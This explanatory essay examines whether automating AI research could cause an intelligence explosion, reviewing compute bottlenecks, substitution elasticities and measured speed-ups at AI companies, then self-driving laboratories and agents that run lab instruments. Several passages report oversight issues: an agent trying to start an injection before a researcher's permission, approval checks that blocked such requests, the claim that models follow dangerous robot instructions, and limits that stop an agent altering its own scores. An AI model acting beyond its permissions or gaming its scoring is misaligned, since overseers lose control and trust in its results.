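AI research is more closely connected to growth than pure mathematics is, because better AI can directly help with further research. AI experiments run entirely on computers. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains a small version and checks whether it performs better.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI did all of this work while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better software. The workforce would be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. The efficiency of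 AI software was then doubling about every six months, and they guess that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

In their illustration, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the table shows three possibilities.

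| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns to research. In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. In the middle row, r is exactly 1, and published estimates for software fall both above and below that value.

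Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in 300 days. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

A company probably couldn't fit a whole round of improvement into 4.8 days if a new model takes months to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the "generation time", and shows that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a generation always took a month, there could be only twelve a year, however large the gain from each. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a bigger percentage gain than the last.

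Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make training more efficient, so companies could train each generation faster. But they would have to give up some gains in capability to do so, and Eth and Davidson themselves note that developers are usually more excited about using such savings to build a more capable model than about making an equally good one more cheaply.

### When experiments need chips

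A more serious objection is that the experiments themselves need scarce chips. Erdil and Barnett argue in their Epoch AI essay that AI research needs experimental data as well as thought. They point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest progress of the kinds of software they have studied, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if experiments drive progress.

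If they are right, adding AI researchers helps only until the chips become the bottleneck. After that, AI research depends on physical work, because the company needs more chips and people have to build the factories that make them. Erdil and Barnett add that AI could also speed up chip production, but only if firms used AI throughout the supply chain and probably in many of the industries that serve it.

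Some AI researchers broadly agree. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

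Most of them said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. They also saw ways to get more out of the same chips. AI workers could watch every experiment, stop the unpromising ones early, and catch subtle mistakes that make a result useless. They could run many more small experiments, for which writing the code often takes longer than running it. They could also work on prompting and on specialised versions of existing models, which needs little computing power.

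Small experiments can mislead, though, because some techniques work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

These are five people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced. Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One of them also doubted that a company would accept the limit on computing, and thought it would probably use some of its AI workers to earn money and buy more chips.

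### Can thinking replace computing?

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. The table uses the standard formula, with computing held fixed and the two inputs equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | Speed of progress with 900 times the thinking | Speed with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
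| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | About 30 times |
| 0.91 | 17 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | 30 times | No limit |

The researchers' guesses of 2 to 20 times therefore fit any elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.93, which is most of the disputed range.

Erdil and Barnett use an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with capital. At that value, they say, a software feedback loop would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself, and that the elasticity there could be 1 or more.

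Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), thinks that estimates from the rest of the economy, about 0.45 to 0.87, are a poor guide to AI research. They often come from cases where the ratio of workers to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work within weeks.

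Another difference is that a factory estimate measures the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

His best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than computing itself, and the number of experiments can grow even if the amount of computing is fixed. For example, if a better algorithm halves the computing an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

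A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these don't get cheaper because the largest models keep growing. Davidson replies that companies could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. This counts against an elasticity near zero, at which a shortage of large experiments would have slowed progress. It counts much less against an elasticity of 0.7, since companies also hired many researchers over the same years.

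Davidson estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and says the exact value makes little difference until AI has multiplied the amount of thinking by about 100,000. It seems to matter sooner than that. With a thousand times the thinking, the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 at the bottom of his range and 32 at the top. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year. He calls the essay a best guess, thrown together quickly.

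A commenter on the essay finds a flaw in how both sides use the formula. The commenter imagines an AI company with today's chips but only one employee, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, the formula implies that unlimited researchers could never work more than about five times as fast as Bob, which is absurd. The limit depends on how scarce thinking is at the start, and nobody has established that thinking and computing are equally scarce today. At the same elasticity, the limit would be about 17 times the starting speed if thinking had a weight of 70%, and 2.3 times if it had a weight of 30%.

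In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted total computing, it was a good substitute for researchers, so a lack of chips need not stop the loop. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, and so in effect counted large experiments, the two inputs were complements, so a lack of chips could stop it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes their estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution.

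Data from four companies can't show which way of counting is right. The answer depends on how often a small experiment predicts what will happen in a large model, which is also what the researchers disagreed about in the interviews.

### How much faster is AI research already?

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work at AI companies for outsiders to look for a speed-up. Counting tasks is one way to start. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are subjective, but listing the tasks separately makes it harder to mistake progress in coding for progress in all of them.

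OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own researchers' use of AI agents under the same six headings. Use grew under all six between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of it. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, their total working time had been less than that of the human staff. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours.

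OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents may have caused this, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power. An episode in August suggests that computing power is still scarce. For security reasons, the company restricted where its researchers could run its Astra models. Within a week, training experiments with those models were using 59% less computing power, and experiments with other models had taken up about 85% of the freed capacity.

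Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from staff time instead. The company divided its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the hours people spend on it. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's own model now leads 26% of the work. If AI could do 26% of the tasks in unlimited quantities and gave no help with the rest, research effort could rise at most 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or 2.2-fold at 0.61. The comparison is rough because a person still supervises the tasks the model leads, and AI probably helps with many of the other tasks too.

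Output per person can rise much faster than progress does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the amount of code per engineer. A comment on a post about this figure by Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why it is hard to interpret. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that the other work is less of a bottleneck than assumed, or that much of the new code has little value. Another commenter reports testing many more ideas than before, because each test takes less effort, but finding good ones about as often.

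Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much employee productivity must rise to double a company's overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold rise. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about a fivefold rise would be enough. This is again a disagreement about elasticity, which, with equal weights and fixed computing, is about 0.5 on Anthropic's estimate and about 0.75 on Redwood Research's. The observed gain is itself doubtful, because it comes from a staff survey. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about AI use, it criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own past research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

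The best measurement so far is of the models rather than the staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

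Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated how good its models were.

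METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic kept getting more computing throughout, so its record can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

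Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's public account was also more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to METR, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

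A twofold speed-up is large, but in the growth models it counts as a one-time gain. If the loop sustains itself, progress should keep accelerating without continual increases in chips and staff, and one year of data from a growing company can't show that.

### Would faster AI research raise growth elsewhere?

Faster AI research would do little for the rest of the economy unless AI also found ideas in other fields or produced goods and services.

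In the feedback model of Davidson and colleagues, the range of work that AI can do matters more than the amount of AI labour. When AI did 5% of the research outside software and chips, and no production, a millionfold increase in AI labour raised output only about 1.4-fold. When AI did half of that research, a hundredfold increase raised output about 3.4-fold.

Faster AI research could widen that range sooner. If AI progressed twice as fast for five years, it would reach the level it would otherwise have reached in ten. Drug companies and battery makers could then automate the thinking in their research five years earlier, and offices could do the same with some of their ordinary work.

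But the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. That is high for fields that depend on laboratories, because a chemist with a much better AI still has to make and test the compound.

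## How self-driving laboratories work

Specialised machines can do much of that making and testing. A self-driving laboratory joins automated equipment to software that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. It doesn't need general-purpose robots, because its designers can remove most of the variation that makes manual work hard for a machine. The benches stay in place, every sample can travel in the same kind of plate or vial, and each machine has one job.

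*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers tightly control these surroundings. They often program an arm's movements in advance and use fixtures to hold every object in the exact position the program specifies.

### The equipment

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with two typical set-ups in *Self-Building Labs*. One, in Toronto, uses 96-well plates, plastic trays that hold 96 small samples in a grid. A liquid handler, a set of pipettes on a motorised frame, fills the wells. A second machine seals the plate, and a third warms it and measures the light each well absorbs or gives off. An arm on a rail carries the plate between the machines.

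The other set-up is RoboChem-Flex, a flow reactor that Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026) present in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*. Pumps push small packets of liquid through narrow tubing under a lamp, whose light drives the reaction. Optical sensors track each packet. An "in-line" instrument connected to the same tubing then analyses the product, so nobody has to carry a sample to it.

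Laboratories can automate work with powders in a similar way. A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has three linked stations. The first prepares the ingredients, the second heats them, and the third handles and analyses the product (Tobias and Wahab, 2025, *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*).

### From one experiment to the next

Chemists describe the work as a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* gives the steps for Ada, a laboratory that develops thin films for solar cells. Robots make a film by mixing an ink, spreading it on a spinning surface and heating it. They test the film by photographing it and measuring how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. A program analyses these measurements to estimate how easily charge moves through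 the film, and designs the next recipe.

Other software, called an orchestrator, turns each recipe into commands, tracks the samples and schedules jobs on the machines. Roch, Häse and colleagues (2020) developed an early orchestrator, *ChemOS*, because they thought the lack of suitable software was seriously holding the field back. Connecting the machines is still awkward because, as Fox and Martens (2026) point out in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, manufacturers use proprietary interfaces and the field has no mature standards for exchanging protocols and data.

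### Bayesian optimisation

The most widely used method for choosing the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation, according to Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*. It has four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the results so far. For each untried condition, the model gives a predicted result and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
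2. Score every untried condition. A condition scores well if its predicted result is good, if the prediction is very uncertain, or both.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

In an example with invented numbers, a chemist wants to find the temperature between 20 and 120 °C that gives the highest yield. Runs at 40 °C and 80 °C have given yields of 35% and 55%. The model assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, so its predictions are more certain near 40 and 80 °C. The score is the expected gain, the average amount by which a new run would beat the best yield so far, counting a run that falls short as zero.

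The table shows four of the untried temperatures. (The model is a Gaussian process, a common choice, with an average yield of 40%, a standard deviation of 20 points and a length scale of 20 °C.)

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected gain | Expected gain after the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 45% | 12 points | 1.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 90 °C | 54% | 9 points | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
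| 100 °C | 50% | 16 points | 4.0 points | Already tried |
| 120 °C | 42% | 20 points | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |

The model predicts the highest yield at 90 °C, but that is so close to 80 °C that a large improvement is unlikely. The predicted yield at 120 °C is low but very uncertain. The best compromise is 100 °C, which has a 37% chance of beating the current best.

Suppose the laboratory tries it and gets 62%. The next run has to beat 62% instead of 55%, and the model's predictions for temperatures near 100 °C are now more certain. All the scores fall, and 120 °C now has the highest.

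If temperature were the only variable, the chemist could try every setting. But five variables with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, too many for a laboratory to run.

The score can include more than yield. A formula in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds the expected value of the result to the information it would provide, then subtracts the experiment's cost and risk.

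Standard Bayesian optimisation also assumes that every experiment follows the same fixed steps. Torresi and Friederich relax this assumption by using measurements taken during the experiment. For example, a laboratory could abandon a film that looked cracked in its photograph and save the time of the later tests.

### Levels of autonomy

Some laboratories automate the bench work but leave people to choose the experiments, and others do the reverse. Tobias and Wahab use a five-level scale of laboratory autonomy that researchers adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

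| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with single tasks | A liquid handler |
| 2 | Also takes on some intellectual work, such as planning a protocol | Aquarium, a planning program |
| 3 | Completes whole cycles, with people stepping in only when something unusual happens | A mobile robot chemist |
| 4 | Also revises its hypotheses in the light of the results | A-Lab |
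| 5 | Does all the research after people set a broad goal | None so far |

These levels are hard to apply consistently. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts A-Lab at level 5 of its own scale. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives a mobile robotic chemist as an example of level 4, not 3. Yet according to the Society of Chemical Industry, the robotics researcher Alterovitz thinks most laboratories are at level 1 or 2 of a similar scale and none has reached level 4.

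Tobias and Wahab prefer another scale, which rates hardware and software separately. They think software matters more for scientific progress, because laboratory robots almost never do anything a person couldn't. But hardware may matter just as much for economic growth, because better software alone doesn't reduce the share of research that needs human hands.

### What language models add

Before Bayesian optimisation can start, someone has to decide what to vary, within what limits, and what to measure. AI agents based on language models can help with this. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that planned experiments for RoboChem-Flex. The operator gave the agent a description of the aim and five files of data on the chemicals and the permitted settings. The agent set up a campaign with six starting experiments and 14 further rounds, and showed the operator a trial request before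 any hardware moved. When one starting experiment gave a yield of zero, the operator and the agent checked the raw measurement. Without such a check, an optimiser might treat a failed run as evidence that the recipe was bad.

Agents can also write the instructions for a machine. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent wrote recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers, and the machine's control software enforced limits on what the agent could do. People entered the measurements that determined the agent's score, so the agent couldn't alter or invent them.

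Such precautions matter more in a laboratory than in a chat window. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

### An agent that chooses what to measure

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested an agent on a real instrument for liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture into its components and then measures the mass of their molecules. The aim was to find the best way to make an organic dye. The agent proposed a plate with six oxidants at four doses each, plus four controls, or 28 wells in total. Chemists reviewed the design.

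The agent couldn't command the instrument directly. A researcher first had to approve the objective, the method, the list of wells, the amount to inject and the maximum number of injections, and switch on the agent's permission to act. Software then checked each request against these limits. A separate program on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on an approved list and that no one else was using the instrument. Requests that passed both checks joined the queue.

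These checks blocked or delayed 12 requests, while the agent made 465 calls to its software tools. One was an injection the agent tried to start before the researcher had given permission. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It also flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed, and neither gave usable data.

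The researcher decided to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to change an approved campaign. The change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval step.

The researcher had asked for measurements of every well, so the live run couldn't show how good the agent was at choosing which to measure. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data, showing the agent each result only after it had selected that well. The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. It identified the best well in every replay that allowed eight or more injections.

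A random order is easy to beat. A chemist could measure one dose of each oxidant, then try the other doses of whichever oxidant did best. With the yields Liu and colleagues measured, this rule would reach the best well after 6.9 injections on average, if the starting dose and the order were random. The agent therefore did about as well as this rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent with fixed rules or with Bayesian optimisation. When the agent had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection.

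The agent's choices would have saved nearly two hours of instrument time compared with a random order. But AI took over only the analysis and the choice of measurements. People had already mixed all 28 samples by hand, left them to react for 16 hours and filtered them.

### Laboratories that run only what they were built for

The main technical limit of a self-driving laboratory is that it can run only the procedures its builders planned for. If a chemist wants to add a filtering step, engineers may have to install another machine, write software to control it and program a new route for the robotic arm. Fox and Martens note that a platform that does one job very well seldom works for another without re-engineering.

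Minor accidents can also stop an automated laboratory. Fox and Martens list clogs, unexpected solids and contamination, which experienced technicians deal with routinely. Wu and colleagues studied three other faults: an arm that stopped halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They solved these by having a person steer the arm remotely, using a camera mounted on it. The laboratory still needs a person, but perhaps one operator could look after several laboratories.

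Bai and colleagues are trying to remove the limit on flexibility with what they call a self-building laboratory. A user gives the system a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of its machines. AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then work out what the laboratory can't yet do and develop the missing abilities.

They first build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. For each machine, they look for an existing 3D model or build an approximate one from photographs and manuals. They then use a camera on the real arm to correct the machines' positions in the twin, where they can test movements without breaking anything.

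The simulation is usually accurate enough for carrying a plate between machines, but not for fitting it into a tight holder. For that, the agents practise with the real arm, using its camera and force sensor. If the plate hits the edge of the holder, the arm pauses and shifts slightly sideways until the force drops, then continues downwards.

Letting a language model reason about every movement was too slow for chemistry, so once a procedure works, the agents save it as an ordinary program. This "skill" can run without the language model unless something unexpected happens.

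One of the hardest skills was opening the drawer of a chromatography instrument designed for people. The arm first pulled the drawer with magnets that the researchers had fitted, but the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open. The agents used the twin to look for another method and chose to hook one finger of the gripper behind the drawer's front panel.

Separate safety software limits the arm's speed and stops it if it meets unexpected resistance. Bai and colleagues say the system mustn't rely on the language model to refuse dangerous instructions, because tests on real robots have shown that GPT-6 Astra and other models will follow them.

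### The quantum-dot experiment

To test the system from start to finish, Bai and colleagues had it make quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that can glow when light shines on them. The system designed 48 mixtures, with two wells for each, varying the acidity and the proportions of the ingredients. It wrote a program of 236 commands for the liquid handler and checked it in a simulator before running it.

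The arm then moved the plate in 19 stages. It took the plate to the sealer, put it down on a stand to change its grip, and loaded it into the plate reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured it every hour. The most alkaline mixtures glowed most strongly at the wavelength of interest.

People still did a good deal of the work. They set the goal, prepared the starting solutions and pipetted them into a source plate. They told the system where each solution was and how many pipette tips it had, and they approved its plan. The Toronto laboratory already had all the main machines.

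The experiment was a single screen, so it didn't test whether the system could use the results to design a better second round. Bai and colleagues also haven't measured how much engineering work the system saves, or whether it needs less help with each new task, but they name both measurements as next steps.

The work on RoboChem-Flex provides some evidence that the agents can work quickly. They built a digital twin of the reactor and a model of its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. They had the published plans, photographs and videos, but not the software that normally runs the platform's experiments. But an operator had to help them find a safe working depth for a needle, because the cameras couldn't show it.

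### Where general-purpose robotics begins

Self-building laboratories can also make some of their own equipment. In another test, the system designed a holder to keep vials in place in a stirring device, made it on a 3D printer and used an arm to fit it. Bai and colleagues have also simulated a wheeled robot that carries samples between workstations, and one that takes a lift to an instrument on another floor, but they haven't yet tried these with real robots. The mobile robot chemist from 2020 had already moved around a real laboratory and used its equipment.

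None of these is a general-purpose robot. The Toronto arm works among familiar machines with plate holders made to fit them, and its skills cover only a few tasks. But it learns those skills in a much less specialised way. A factory arm could also practise in a digital twin, adjust its movements with a force sensor and save what worked. Bai and colleagues cite several recent studies in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots in simulation, and reports of it controlling real ones.

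The case for faster growth without robots is therefore clearest for laboratories that repeat procedures their builders planned. A system that could quickly learn any task at the lab bench would remove much more of the physical bottleneck in research. But it could probably learn many factory and warehouse jobs too, so some of the extra growth would come from automating manual work.

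## What self-driving laboratories have achieved

Published claims about how much self-driving laboratories speed up research range from twofold to a thousandfold, according to Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a review of the evidence. One reason for the enormous range is that "faster" can mean at least four things:

- **Experiments needed.** The laboratory reaches a given result in fewer experiments than some other method would take. Researchers call the ratio the acceleration factor. If choosing at random takes 120 experiments and the algorithm takes 20, the factor is 6.
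- **Samples per day.** Machines make and test more samples, partly because they also work at night.
- **Cost per sample.** Each sample uses less material and less paid time.
- **Time to a validated result.** This runs until somebody has confirmed that the new material or process works well enough to use.

The last measure matters most for growth, and it may barely improve even when the first two improve greatly. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a project in which the algorithm needs a sixth as many experiments and the machines run ten times as many per day.

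| Stage | By hand | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the procedure | 3 months | 3 months |
| Screening | 3 months (120 samples, 2 a day) | 1 day (20 samples, 20 a day) |
| Repeating, scaling up and durability tests | 18 months | 18 months |
| Total | 24 months | 21 months |

The self-driving laboratory makes screening about 60 times as fast but shortens the project by only an eighth. If the group has to build the laboratory first, the project takes longer than it would have by hand.

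Cost per sample depends heavily on how long the laboratory stays useful. Equipment that costs $500,000 adds $500 to the cost of each sample if a research group makes 1,000 samples before its interests change, but $10 if it makes 50,000.

### Compared with what?

In a review, Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% had tried to compare performance with an alternative. The review lists 33 acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tend to be higher when there are more settings to vary.

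In 19 of the 33 comparisons, the alternative is choosing experiments at random, which no competent chemist would do. Another six use a grid or a similar evenly spread design, and six use a different algorithm. One compares people with random choice, and only one compares an algorithm with people. That test used a computer model with one variable. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of 1.3.

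People find it easiest to optimise a single variable. The review also describes a harder test, in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to improve a reaction with ten dimensions, using stored results. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. So algorithms can beat experts at this kind of search, but the median of 6 doesn't measure how large their advantage over experts is.

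Only seven of the 33 factors come from what the review classes as physical head-to-head campaigns, while the rest replay stored data or use a computer model. The median of the seven is 18, but two of the laboratories show how much these factors depend on the way they are counted.

One self-driving laboratory, called BEAR, searched for tough 3D-printed structures. Its acceleration factor is the number of tests needed to reach a target using an evenly spaced grid of designs, divided by the number its algorithm needed. The factor is 18 if the target is the best structure in the grid, and 56 if the target is the best one the algorithm found. Yet for the same number of tests, the algorithm's best structure was only about 1.2 times as good as the grid's.

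The other, Smart Dope, makes quantum dots. It first ran 150 evenly spread experiments and trained its algorithm on the results. The algorithm then beat the best of those results within four rounds, raising a measure of light emission from 151% to 158%. The reported acceleration factor of 37.5 matches 150 ÷ 4, but the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments. If they count towards its total, the acceleration disappears. Adesiji and colleagues point out that benchmarks often leave out preparatory experiments.

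Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, argue against judging self-driving laboratories by a single acceleration factor. A laboratory can run more experiments without producing better evidence for its claims. They want separate counts of attempted experiments, valid experiments and claims that later tests confirm.

### From Adam to the A-Lab

The early landmarks were in biology. Adam, a "robot scientist" from 2009, tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, its successor from 2015, looked for drugs. In *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) explain that automation came later to materials science, partly because powders and thick slurries are harder for robots to handle than liquids.

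The A-Lab was built to handle powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were materials that computer calculations had predicted to be stable.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known compounds. The calculations had assumed that each kind of atom has its own fixed places in the crystal, but in many real compounds two kinds of atom share the same places at random. If this disordered version of a compound is already known, making it is not a discovery, even if a database lists the ordered version as new. The two versions can be hard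 to tell apart by X-ray diffraction, the method the A-Lab used to identify its products.

Szymanski and colleagues then checked the X-ray patterns by hand. In an *Author Correction*, they removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the AI's training data and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Brown and colleagues were still citing 41 new compounds in February 2026.

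Even after the correction, the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets, which is a considerable feat of automation. But 30 of those 36 came from recipes that AI had based on published ones, so the lab's ability to learn from failed attempts contributed less than the headline suggests. Learning from them did improve the yield for nine targets, including six whose yield was initially zero. The paper doesn't measure a speed-up, because no chemists attempted the same targets by hand.

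### Cheaper proteins

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A technician mixes DNA that encodes the protein with "lysate", the contents of broken-open bacteria, and adds chemicals that supply energy and building materials. The best proportions are hard to predict, so finding them is a good task for a self-driving laboratory.

OpenAI connected GPT-5, a model it has since superseded, to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six months. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous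 record of $698, set by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. The yield per litre rose by 27%.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the AI. The $698 is a published figure, not a result from a side-by-side comparison. Halfway through the project, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. Around the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Performance then jumped, but with so many changes at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

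Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture. The cost of the other chemicals fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, which accounts for only $34 of the $276 saved. The other 88% of the saving came from using less lysate and DNA per gram. GPT-5's mixtures contained smaller doses of both, but the staff's improvements may have made those doses sufficient.

The project also shows a weakness of fast screening. The record mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes that people filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the tiny wells the robots used, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the wells. Results in the wells therefore imperfectly predicted what would work best in tubes, and staff had to retest promising mixtures.

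OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. The study also had no comparison group of chemists or random mixtures, so it doesn't give an acceleration factor.

### Announcements and comparisons

Many of the most striking claims come from the developers. Lila Sciences, an American company that builds what it calls "Science Factories", says it found new catalysts for making hydrogen in four months. In *The scientific sprint*, an article by Brodsky for IBM, Lila's chief executive compares this with the decade that conventional methods would take. That would be a 30-fold speed-up, but the decade is an estimate by experts.

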